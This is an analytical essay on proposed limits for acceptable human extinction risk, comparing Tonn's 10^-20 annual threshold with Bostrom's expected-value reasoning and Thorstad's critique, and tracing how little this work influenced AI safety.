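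A defender of the limit could reply that it covers only the risks people create. Of Tonn's three obligations, only fairness supports this reply, because it concerns what the living do to later generations, and nobody imposes an asteroid on anyone. Under the other two, people should do something about asteroids if they can, because an impact would leave humanity's business as unfinished as a nuclear war would and close off the same options.

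Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven drew nearly the opposite lesson from asteroids. They discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk, which is about 10^-9 a year. A more conservative version requires the artificial risk to be very small compared with 10^-9. The test would not have settled the argument about the Brookhaven collider, because only the most optimistic of the five astronomical bounds on its risk that Kent examined is below 10^-9 a year. The main supernova bound is twice that limit.

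Kent also objected to the reasoning behind the test, asking why one risk, even a distressingly high one, should justify taking another that is easy to avoid. Nearly everyone alive today will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy if it argued that natural causes kill far more. Kent did not dismiss the test, because he had met many thoughtful people who found some version of it reasonable.

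The test also assumes either that people can do nothing about asteroids or that the risk is small enough to tolerate. Kent doubted the first assumption in 2003, and it has looked weaker since 2022, when NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour. Once people can deflect an asteroid, leaving it alone is a choice, which makes the distinction between natural and artificial risks less clear.

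A limit on artificial risks alone could make people less safe. Suppose a deflection system removed an asteroid risk of 10^-9 a year but created a risk of 10^-12 a year that someone would use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. The system would make extinction by asteroid 1,000 times less likely, yet a limit of 10^-20 on artificial risks would forbid it. To avoid this, the limit would have to apply to a project's net effect on risk.

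### How reliable can a safety argument be?

To judge a new project against the limit, a government has to rely on somebody's argument that the project is safe, and that argument may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let r be the risk of disaster according to the argument, f the probability that the argument is flawed, and u the risk of disaster if it is. The overall risk is

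(1 − f) × r + f × u

In their example, a reported risk of 10^-9 becomes about 10^-6. This happens if, for instance, f and u are both one in 1,000:

0.999 × 10^-9 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

Almost all of the risk comes from the second term. Even if the argument's estimate of the risk were 10^-20, or zero, the overall figure would still be one in a million.

Assuming a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic, because the theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected an explosion of about six megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. At Brookhaven, both groups of physicists misread what their own bounds implied about safety.

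If u is one in 1,000, f must be at most 10^-17 to meet a limit of 10^-20. It is hard to think of an argument about the physical world that deserves that much confidence.

But u may be far lower than one in 1,000, because a flaw in a safety argument usually removes a reason for confidence without providing any reason to expect a disaster. If an engineer's proof that a new toaster cannot destroy the Earth contains a mistake, the toaster is still harmless. The formula therefore does not show that every project is dangerous. But if f is one in 1,000, u must be 10^-17 or less to meet Tonn's limit, and establishing that would take another argument, which could also be flawed.

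Several arguments together might do better. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and they failed independently, six would be enough, because the chance that all six were wrong would be 10^-18. But arguments about the same danger tend to share assumptions. Kent pointed out that the astronomical bounds at Brookhaven were not independent of the theoretical arguments, since the bounds also relied on theory about how strangelets form, move and decay. With even a one-in-a-million chance that all six arguments shared a mistake, the overall risk could not fall below 10^-9.

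The difficulty also depends on what kind of probability the limit applies to. Beard and colleagues distinguish probabilities based on how often something happens from probabilities that express how strongly someone believes it will. Brookhaven's collider may well have met a limit of 10^-20 on how often such an experiment would end in disaster, but nobody can confirm this. People can at least try to check a limit on how strongly a reasonable person should expect disaster, but hardly any project dangerous enough to need a safety argument would meet it. A regulator can act only on this second kind of limit, although Tonn's claim that the world meets the standard for human extinction "by chance, not by design" fits the first kind better.

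### One project or a thousand?

Suppose scientists could verify such tiny risks, and a laboratory planned 1,000 experiments, each with an extinction risk of 5 × 10^-21, half the limit. The combined risk would be 5 × 10^-18, or 500 times the limit, so a single application for the whole programme would fail. But the laboratory could get every experiment approved by applying for each one separately.

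Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, shows that this is a general problem with thresholds. The strong form of the precautionary principle that Stefánsson discusses requires governments to guard against possible catastrophes even when the science is uncertain. It would forbid almost everything unless some risks were excluded. One way to exclude them is to set a threshold for the risk of catastrophe and require governments to prefer any option at or below it to any option above it.

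Stefánsson proves that if the same governments are also willing to accept some additional risk of catastrophe for a large enough benefit, they will violate a condition called Sub-alternative Dominance. Roughly, someone who prefers one plan to another in every respect should prefer that plan as a whole, provided the respects don't affect one another. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season should prefer to live in Boston.

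Under a threshold rule, each chemical in a set of farm chemicals can be acceptable while the set as a whole is not, even if no chemical makes any other more harmful. A regulator therefore cannot safely decide on each chemical when a farmer asks to use it. The regulator would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever want to use, which is impossible.

The natural remedy is to limit the total risk and give each project a share. Radiation regulators do something similar. Britain limits a member of the public's dose from regulated artificial sources to one millisievert a year, and recommends that any single new source contribute no more than 0.3. This works because only a few sources affect any one person much. Every source of extinction risk affects everyone, so the shares would have to cover all the dangerous activities in the world, including those nobody has thought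 of yet. If natural risks count towards the total, the risk from asteroids alone exceeds the limit, leaving no share for any project.

A regulator might instead adjust the threshold to suit each decision. Stefánsson accepts that this could avoid the formal problem, but doubts that a flexible threshold would offer any practical guidance.

Limiting only the risk that each project adds leads to a different problem. Suppose a government follows a rule of ignoring any increase smaller than 10^-20 and deciding on the benefits. Two projects each add 9 × 10^-21 and bring worthwhile benefits, so the government prefers one project to none and two to one. Together, however, they add 1.8 × 10^-20, which is above the limit, so it also prefers none to two. Stefánsson proves that any rule of this kind can produce circular preferences if it also allows trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits.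 Most philosophers consider this a more serious fault than violating Sub-alternative Dominance.

Both proofs assume that a large enough benefit can sometimes make up for a higher risk of catastrophe. A defender of thresholds could deny this, but Stefánsson thinks the denial is too implausible to discuss seriously. Stefánsson's example is AI research, which most people support for benefits such as safer roads and better medical diagnoses, despite warnings that it could cause a catastrophe.

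### Should people ignore risks below the limit?

A government can also treat a threshold as permission to stop thinking about a risk. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting civilians, and both commanders ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. He cannot ignore a 0.4% chance of that, so he must not fire. If Doris's missile malfunctions, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit, so she ignores both possibilities and fires.

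Tonn's limit is less vulnerable to this trick than a limit on killing civilians would be, because extinction is the same outcome whatever causes it. A regulator can add up the probabilities of every way a project might cause extinction and compare the total with the limit. The regulator must not let a laboratory treat strangelets and black holes as separate outcomes that each fall below the limit.

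Barrington also objects that people who ignore small risks will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. If people ignored risks below 10^-20, they would have no reason to reduce a risk from 9 × 10^-21 to 10^-30, even if doing so were free. This hardly matters at such tiny probabilities, but it would matter a great deal with a looser limit, such as one in a million a year, because a government could then ignore an extinction risk of nine in ten million.

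Barrington's own proposal, Filtered Maximization, avoids this indifference. It first discards any option that carries too great a risk of violating a duty, then chooses among the rest by expected value, where risks below the threshold still count. This would be a sensible way to apply a limit on extinction risk, provided some options pass the first step.

On the published estimates, no policy would meet a limit of one in 10^20. Suppose one policy leaves the annual extinction probability at one in 1,000 and another lowers it to one in a million. The second is clearly better, but both far exceed the limit. The threshold rule that Stefánsson considers ranks an option under the threshold ahead of one above it, but does not rank two options that are both above it.

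A government could add a second rule requiring it to choose the option with the lowest risk when every option exceeds the limit. But it would then have to accept any sacrifice for any reduction in risk. For example, it would have to impoverish the whole world to lower the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.0999999% if no other policy lowered it further.

A more reasonable addition would be to require governments to keep reducing the risk as far as is practicable, as HSE does for industrial hazards, or to rank the options by expected value. Either rule would favour the policy that lowers the risk to one in a million, unless its costs were enormous. But governments would then be making every decision by the added rule. The limit would show only that the risk was still too high, which they would have known from the start.

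### Seven ways to estimate the risk

Tonn returned to these practical questions with Dorian Stiefel. In their 2013 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Tonn and Stiefel evaluated seven methods that researchers could use to estimate the probability of extinction. Four were established methods:

- Simple elicitation, which means asking experts for a probability.
- A "whole evidence" Bayesian method, which revises an initial probability in the light of the evidence as a whole.
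- Evidential reasoning with imprecise probabilities, which gives a range instead of a single figure.
- Bayesian networks, which link events in a diagram and give each a probability that depends on the events leading to it.

The other three methods were newer. One uses broad scans of current trends to model how they influence one another. In another, experts estimate a probability after being given extinction scenarios as reference points. The last uses extensive computing power to model many possible worlds.

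Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods on nine criteria. Two were the effort required of the experts and of whoever ran the exercise. Four others were how well a method could represent extinction itself, whether it could use scientific estimates of contributing events, how transparent it was, and how easily researchers could explain it to non-experts. The last three were its acceptability to academics, its credibility and usefulness to policymakers, and its accuracy in other contexts. Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods, which suggests that no single method did well enough on all nine.

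Beard and colleagues endorsed most of Tonn and Stiefel's recommendations and scored a wider range of methods, from "Very Low" to "High", for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness. Analytical approaches such as the doomsday argument were highly accessible but scored "Very Low" on the other three criteria. Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to make more use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own.

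Accuracy in other contexts is probably the most important criterion for Tonn's limit and is also the hardest to satisfy. A forecaster can build a track record on events that happen one time in ten, or even one time in 1,000, but not on events that happen one time in 10^20.

A Bayesian network can produce a figure that small, but the figure would be very sensitive to errors in the inputs. If extinction requires ten events in a row, each with a 1% chance given the ones before, its probability is 10^-20. If each chance is really 2%, the probability is about 10^-17, or 1,000 times higher. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance for events that have never happened.

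Combining methods does not help much either. If one method gives one in 10^20 and another gives one in 10,000, the average is one in 20,000. The average could fall below Tonn's limit only if every method gave an extremely low figure. Combining methods is still good advice for someone trying to find out whether the risk is closer to one in 100 or one in a million, which is more useful to know.

### From doing nothing to a war footing

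In their 2014 paper on how societies should respond to the risk of extinction, Tonn and Stiefel replaced the single estimate with upper and lower probabilities, which bracket a probability too uncertain to state as one figure. They described several patterns that these pairs might follow over 1,000 years. They considered six levels of action, from doing nothing (Level I) to "an extreme war footing" in which economies are organised around reducing the risk (Level VI). They used three philosophical perspectives, "no regrets", "fairness" and "maintain options", to help determine which level is appropriate.

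Numbers from other sources can illustrate the framework. Suppose the lower probability of extinction over the next 1,000 years is one in a million, roughly Kent's lower figure for asteroids alone, and the upper probability is 63%, which follows from the Stern Review's assumption of 0.1% a year. If Tonn's limit is read as annual, it allows a probability of 10^-17 over the same period.

Both probabilities exceed the limit, the lower one by a factor of 100 billion. A society applying the limit would therefore have to act in either case, but could not use it to decide how much to do. A modest programme to track asteroids might be enough for a one-in-a-million risk over 1,000 years, while a 63% risk could justify something close to Level VI.

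The three perspectives might narrow the choice, depending on how one interprets them. Climate policy uses the term "no-regrets" for measures worth taking even if the threat never materialises. Better surveillance for new diseases is one such measure, and a society could justify it at either end of the range.

The loosest version of fairness allows a risk of one in a million a year, or about 0.1% over 1,000 years. The lower probability is well within this limit, but the upper one is about 630 times the limit, so whether the risk is fair depends on which probability is used.

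The aim of maintaining options is a reason to use the upper probability, because extinction is irreversible. But a war footing would also take away many options, possibly for a very long time. If a society had to stay at Level VI until the upper probability fell from 63% to 10^-17, it would have to halve that probability 56 times.

This makes it hard to see how a society could use the framework with a limit of 10^-20. The framework is more helpful with a looser limit, such as 0.1% over 1,000 years. A society could then do little if both probabilities were below the limit, take strong action if both were above it, and fund research if one was above and the other below.

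### Did Tonn keep the limit?

The three perspectives of 2014 closely resemble the three obligations Tonn used in 2009. Fairness and maintaining options appear in both lists, and "no regrets" takes the place of unfinished business. The two ideas may be related, since people might regret leaving humanity's work incomplete. But if "no regrets" means what it does in climate policy, it is advice about which precautions to take first, whereas unfinished business is a reason to care about extinction at all. The change of name alone does not show that Tonn gave up the earlier criterion.

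The abstract of the 2014 paper refers to an "acceptable threshold" without giving a number. It is unclear whether Tonn kept, revised or left out the limit of 10^-20 in later work, such as the 2018 paper on obligations to future generations and the 2021 book on extinction. The 2014 framework can work with any threshold, so Tonn could have dropped 10^-20 and kept the rest of the approach.

### Starting with the easiest precautions

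Tonn and Stiefel matched the level of sacrifice to the size of the risk, while Baum argues that it is better in practice to start with actions that require less sacrifice or are desirable for other reasons. For example, some precautions against pandemics also improve public health in ordinary years, and cancelling a dangerous physics experiment saves money.

Baum agrees that people should care about the far future but doubts that many do. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved 100 years from now at 8% a year, which makes one life saved today worth about 2,200 saved a century later. A government would probably fail to persuade such people to accept a war footing for the sake of distant generations. It could win their support for cheaper measures by pointing to benefits they would live to see.

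These measures do not require anyone to know whether the risk of extinction exceeds 10^-20. Baum accepts that some more demanding precautions, such as giving up a dangerous technology or building advanced refuges, may be justified only by their benefits to the far future. Before adopting one, a government would need at least a rough idea of how much it would reduce the risk and how much that reduction was worth.

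## How does the Oxford expected-value argument differ?

One way to value a reduction in risk is to calculate its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In the decade when Tonn proposed a limit on extinction risk, Nick Bostrom was developing an expected-value argument at Oxford. He relied on the same enormous number of future lives as Tonn, but used it to decide what people should work on first.

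### Bostrom's definition and rule

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom defined existential risks to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. He sorted existential disasters into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (humanity survives but never develops much further), "shrieks" (an advanced civilisation achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable) and "whimpers" (a civilisation gradually loses the things people value). Tonn's limit covers only extinction, so a world that met it could still end in a crunch or a shriek.

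Under this definition, a permanent halt to technological development is also an existential disaster, of a type Bostrom called a "crunch". Permanently banning most research would therefore be an existential disaster, even if it were the only way to get the annual risk of extinction below 10^-20.

The same paper proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Bostrom returned to the rule in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he called it "a kind of satisficing rule" because it treats every okay outcome as good enough. A limit on risk is also satisficing, but it treats every sufficiently low probability of disaster as good enough, whereas under Maxipok a lower probability is always better.

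Bostrom contrasted Maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can eliminate extinction risk completely, so every action has extinction as its worst case. Under maximin, people should therefore do whatever is most enjoyable if extinction is imminent, or as he put it, "start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

Taken literally, Maxipok would justify any sacrifice for a minuscule gain in safety. Bostrom avoided this by calling it at best a rule of thumb, since there are other moral objectives. He even used a limit in one passage, about using force against a country that recklessly develops dangerous nanotechnology. He wrote that the intervention should reduce the threat "to an acceptable level" and go no further, but did not say what that level was.

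### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Bostrom made the argument from future lives in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the stars in our part of the universe could support so many people that humanity loses trillions of potential lives for each second it delays settling them. He still concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed, because the stars will last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, which is about as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing all of it.

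His 2013 paper gives a more modest example, in which humanity never leaves the Earth. Suppose that a billion people are alive at any time, each lives 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years. That gives 10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2 = 10^16 future lives. If an action lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, its expected value is

10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives

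or 100 million. Kent's limit of 10^-22 a year came from nearly the same calculation, with ten billion people instead of one billion.

Others reached similar conclusions independently of Oxford. Matheny was a health economist and a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins, and worked on biological threats at the Center for Biosecurity. Health economists routinely ask how much it costs to give someone an extra year of life. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, asked the same about defending the Earth against asteroids. The calculation assumed that a $20 billion system would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over a century, and that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion. The future then holds 1.6 × 10^16 years of human life, and the system saves

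0.5 × 10^-6 × 1.6 × 10^16 = 8 × 10^9 life-years

at $2.50 each. Nearly all of these years belong to people not yet born. If only the ten billion people alive at the time counted, and each had 40 years left, the cost would be about $100,000 per life-year.

Newberry later built directly on Matheny's work in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, a report for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill have estimated that asteroid detection in the 1980s and 1990s had an expected cost of 14 cents per life saved.

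### One set of inputs, two instructions

Suppose that 10^16 future lives depend on humanity's survival. An extinction risk of 10^-20 a year then costs an average of

10^-20 × 10^16 = 10^-4 lives a year

This is one life every 10,000 years or, if people live for 100 years, less than four days of one person's life each year.

A limit of this kind is a tolerable loss, here 10^-4 lives a year, divided by the number of future lives. The expected value of a precaution is the reduction in risk multiplied by the number of future lives. More future lives therefore make the limit stricter and every precaution more valuable. But setting the limit requires judging how much loss is tolerable, while the expected-value method requires estimating what each precaution costs and what else could be done with the money.

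The table shows the difference by comparing four ways a government could spend $1 billion this year, assuming that each precaution affects only this year's risk. For malaria nets, it uses the charity evaluator GiveWell's figure of $5,000 per life saved, which the philosopher David Thorstad cites in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023).

| Use of $1 billion | Extinction risk before | Extinction risk after | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
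|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make laboratory A safe | 10^-18 | 0 | 0.01 | $100 billion |
| Make laboratory B safe | 10^-21 | 0 | 0.00001 | $100 trillion |
| Defend against asteroids | 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-10 | 5 million | $200 |
| Buy malaria nets | – | – | 200,000 | $5,000 |

If a limit of 10^-20 a year applies to each laboratory, A must close or become safe, whatever the cost, and B can carry on. The limit does not help the government choose between asteroid defence and malaria nets. Under the expected-value method, the government should pay for asteroid defence first and malaria nets next, and should leave both laboratories alone. It should even let A keep running if A's research saves more than one life a century.

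The expected-value method also has a stopping point, but it depends on prices. If $5,000 can save a life elsewhere, removing a risk of 10^-20 for a year is worth 50 cents, so a precaution that costs more isn't worth buying.

Tonn's limit can also be the less cautious of the two. Bostrom thinks there could be at least 10^52 future lives if humanity spreads through space and most people are digital minds. An annual risk of 10^-20 would then mean an expected loss of 10^32 lives a year, and Tonn's "very stringent standard" would be far too lax.

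### Risks that reduce other risks

Under the expected-value method, taking a large risk can be the better choice because the method counts what people give up by avoiding it. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the most likely causes of extinction, but thought developing superintelligence early was desirable because it could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. He also wanted people to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, an approach he called differential technological development.

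Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction without superintelligence. Developing it carries a 5% risk, but if all goes well the risk from everything else falls to 5%. The chance of survival rises from 80% to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so Maxipok favours going ahead. If developing it carries a 20% risk instead, the chance of survival falls to 76%, and Maxipok favours waiting. A limit of 10^-20 on new risks forbids going ahead in both cases.

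The flexible answer is better if the estimates are good. But the people making the estimates may want to build the technology, and an optimistic guess of 5% when the true risk is 20% would reverse the decision. Kent had a similar worry about physicists assessing their own collider. The limit is much harder to manipulate this way, since nobody could plausibly argue that the risk from superintelligence is below 10^-20.

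The expected-value method can also rank options that all exceed the limit. Lowering an annual risk from 0.1% to 0.0999999% saves ten million expected lives out of 10^16, but that probably wouldn't justify impoverishing eight billion people.

### If future people count for less

Some people think that preventing someone's birth is no loss. If the government counts only the eight billion people alive today, the asteroid defence in the table saves four expected lives, at $250 million each, and malaria nets are far better value. If the tolerable loss stays at 10^-4 lives a year, the limit becomes about 10^-14, and laboratory A can stay open.

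The disagreement therefore matters for both methods, though it is easier to overlook in a risk limit. A regulator who adopts the figure 10^-20 may not know that it depends on counting people who don't exist yet.

The expected-value argument can partly hold even if only existing people count. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that reducing existential risk would then cost about $10,000 per life-year. This is worse value than the best global health programmes offer, but still good by the standards of rich countries.

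Someone who is undecided could also give future lives less weight. In the table, asteroid defence beats malaria nets if future lives count for more than about 4% as much as present ones. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to average moral views like this.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad, who also worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, makes the most developed criticism of the expected-value argument. Many people believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the first belief undermines the second.

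He starts with a simple model, which he credits to Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk of extinction is 20% a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

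Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival brings this century's value plus the value of the future after it, or v + v(1 − r) ÷ r, which simplifies to v ÷ r. The reduction is therefore worth

f × r × v ÷ r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, the same as halving it from 2% to 1%, because people in the more dangerous world remove ten times as much risk but protect a future a tenth as long. Eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only one century.

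Bostrom's example concerns a fixed 10^-8 reduction in risk, which is worth 10^-8 × v ÷ r. This value falls as the risk, r, rises. If there are a billion people who each live 100 years, v is a billion lives. The table applies the model to his example.

| Extinction risk in each century | Expected future lives | Value of reducing this century's risk by 10^-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 billion | 50 lives |
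| 1% | 99 billion | 1,000 lives |
| 0.1% | About 1 trillion | 10,000 lives |
| One in a million | About 10^15 | 10 million lives |
| None for a billion years | 10^16 | 100 million lives |

The last row gives the figure from Bostrom's paper. If the risk is 20% a century, the same precaution is worth two million times less.

Thorstad explains the gap by distinguishing the risk in each century from the cumulative risk over the billion years. Bostrom's calculation is correct if the 10^-8 is a reduction in cumulative risk. But for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk in each must average less than about two in a million. Many people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. A reduction in cumulative risk that looks tiny may therefore require an enormous improvement in every century, and people alive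 now cannot control the risk in most of them.

The same problem affects estimates for particular hazards. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. With 10^16 life-years at stake, one of their models gave a cost as low as $18 per life-year. Thorstad added a 20% risk per century from all causes, which raised the cost to about $7,100. It rose to about $35,000 when he also assumed that the spending would lower the biological risk only in this century. He puts the cost of the best global health programmes at around $100 per life-year.

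Making the future more valuable strengthens the case for reducing extinction risk less than one might expect. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad supposes that the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, perhaps because the population grows and people live better. If the risk is 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth less than five times the present century. If the risk is 0.2%, the same cut is worth nearly 50,000 times the present century. If all centuries are equally valuable and the risk is 20%, lowering the risk by a tenth in every century, if possible, would be worth only five-ninths of the present century.

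Thorstad thinks the best hope for the expected-value argument is the "time of perils" hypothesis that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next two, and one in a million per century after that. Reducing this century's risk by 10^-8 would then be worth about 6.4 million lives instead of 50. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported.

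### How likely does lasting safety have to be?

Several replies argue that the original argument can work even if lasting safety is unlikely. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposes that there is only a 10% chance that humanity can ever reach a state with almost no extinction risk. He also supposes that, if a precaution prevents one disaster, there is a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone before humanity reaches that state. These two chances make the precaution 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed. In Bostrom's example, 100 million lives would become one million, which is still far more than 50.

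*Extinction risk and longtermism* questions the assumption that the risk is constant. Asteroids and nuclear weapons threaten people for as long as they exist, but the danger from superintelligence might largely pass once people have survived its arrival. Superintelligence may also be impossible, in which case it poses no danger. The post gives a subjective guess of 5% to 10% for the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

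Uncertainty about a constant risk also makes a long future more likely than a single estimate suggests. At the Stern Review's 0.1% a year, humanity has almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance is 37%. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, almost all of which comes from the lower rate.

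In *The nontrivial probability gambit* (December 2025), Thorstad replied that his critics were assigning probabilities such as 1% without offering much new evidence. It is easy to invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as one in which everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols, but nobody should give that a 1% chance. The form of the time of perils hypothesis that supports the highest values combines three strong claims: that risk is high now, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad doubts that the probability of all three being true is obviously near 1%, or even 10^-5 or 10^-15.

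The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the critics, replied in a comment that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He noted that Thorstad's published paper had called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive", and argued that an inconclusive case is enough when the stakes are this high.

Yetter-Chappell is right that the argument can succeed even if the hypothesis is unproven or improbable, but it fails if the hypothesis is improbable enough. Greaves and MacAskill have suggested that $1 billion of careful spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. At that price, Bostrom's reduction of 10^-8 costs $1 million, which would save 200 lives if spent on malaria nets. With a constant risk of 20% a century, the reduction saves only 50 lives. To make up the difference, the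 chance that humanity survives to reach lasting safety has to be about 1.5 in a million. A probability of 10^-5 is therefore enough to favour reducing existential risk, but 10^-15 is not.

This result is sensitive to the other inputs. With today's population of eight billion instead of Bostrom's one billion, the reduction saves 400 lives even if lasting safety is impossible. If $1 billion buys only a hundredth of the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill suggest, that smaller reduction saves four. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable, but objects mainly to the claim that it is astronomically more valuable than other good causes.

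### Does the objection affect a limit?

The objection also applies to any limit based on the number of future lives, since such a limit loosens as existing dangers grow. If the existing risk is 20% a century, surviving this century secures about five billion expected lives in Bostrom's example instead of 10^16. An expected loss of 10^-4 lives a year then corresponds to an annual probability of 2 × 10^-14, so the limit on a new danger is two million times looser than 10^-20.

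This seems perverse, because the more recklessly everyone else behaves, the more risk a new laboratory may impose.

The problem disappears if the limit applies to all dangers together. A world that met such a limit would have almost no extinction risk, so its people could expect the full 10^16 future lives, and the limit would stay at 10^-20. But the calculation is of little use to a world far above the limit. If people lower the total risk from 20% to 2% a century, the expected loss in any one year stays at about ten million lives, because the risk is a tenth as great and the expected future is about ten times as long.

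A duty need not depend on how many lives are at stake. It is wrong to poison a patient who has a month to live, even though the poison takes away much less life than it would from a healthy person. The loosest version of fairness, which limits each person's risk of death to one in a million a year, avoids the objection for the same reason, but its limit is far higher than 10^-20.

Continuing risk in later centuries also weakens the argument from a duty to complete unfinished business. If the work takes another 1,000 years and the risk is 20% a century, the chance of finishing is about 11%. Eliminating the risk in this century alone would raise it only to 13%. If the work takes a million years, nothing people do in a single century noticeably changes the chance of finishing.

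Thorstad concludes that existential risk is partly a problem of coordination between generations. On his simple model, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 0.1% is worth slightly less than one century of human life. If every later generation did the same, the expected future would grow from four centuries to 999. The difference is a reason to want a rule that binds every generation, as Tonn's obligations are supposed to, though people alive now cannot make their successors follow it.

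## Why did this work have little influence on AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of its early supporters also worked on existential risk, so they would most likely have learned of Tonn's limit through the literature on that subject, in which Bostrom was the most influential writer.

In a note to his 2013 paper, Bostrom called scholarly treatments of existential risk, or even of human extinction, "rare" and gave four examples: his own 2002 paper, Leslie's book, Matheny's paper and a 2009 book by Willard Wells. The note omits Tonn's paper on acceptable risk and the special issue of *Futures*, both also from 2009. Because Bostrom was only giving examples, the omission is weak evidence that this work had little influence. But he could easily have known about Tonn. He thanked Seth Baum for comments, and Baum had compiled the 2011 bibliography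 in which only Bostrom had more entries than Tonn.

The same gap appears in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of existential risk studies up to 2020. Beard and Torres date the unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, published three years after Tonn's "Transcending oblivion", and mention futures studies mainly as a discipline that H. G. Wells helped to found. They cite Tonn once, in an endnote, for his paper with Stiefel on methods of estimating risk. Beard had co-written the review that endorsed most of that paper's recommendations, so at least one of them knew some of Tonn's work well.

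Beard and Torres place themselves in a newer school that studies how hazards interact and is less interested in maximising future value. That gives them some reason to look for neglected predecessors outside Oxford, so the fact that they barely mention Tonn is stronger evidence that his work had little influence.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) uses citation counts to show how dominant Bostrom's work is. By May 2021, his 2002 and 2013 papers averaged 523 citations each on Google Scholar, while a 2018 paper in *Futures* by Liu, Lauta and Maas, which proposed a different framework, had 24. Much of the gap comes from the papers' ages, since Bostrom's averaged about 39 citations each per year since publication and the newer paper eight. The comparison does not include Tonn or Matheny. Most academic papers get few citations, so Bostrom's success may need more explanation than Tonn's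 obscurity.

### Where the futurists and the AI researchers met

The two groups had some contact. In 2015 Tonn and Baum edited an issue of *Futures* on confronting catastrophic threats. Baum wrote in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* that they wanted the issue to be more practical than earlier collections, including the 2009 special issue.

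Several contributors worked on AI or on the long-term future. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher and computer scientist, co-wrote an article on quantum computers that could break encryption. Milan Ćirković argued that preventing an AI catastrophe might take a world government, which could also stop AIs from running simulations of humanity, making it less likely that people are living in one now. Miles Brundage, who later worked on policy at OpenAI, reviewed Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brundage agreed that advanced AI was a major threat but thought Bostrom gave "little insight" into which technologies to speed up or slow down.

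But the editors did not mention Tonn's limit when they presented the issue. *Introduction* (Baum and Tonn, 2015) cites Bostrom, Matheny and the 2009 special issue, but not Tonn's paper on acceptable risk, and does not discuss what level of risk is acceptable.

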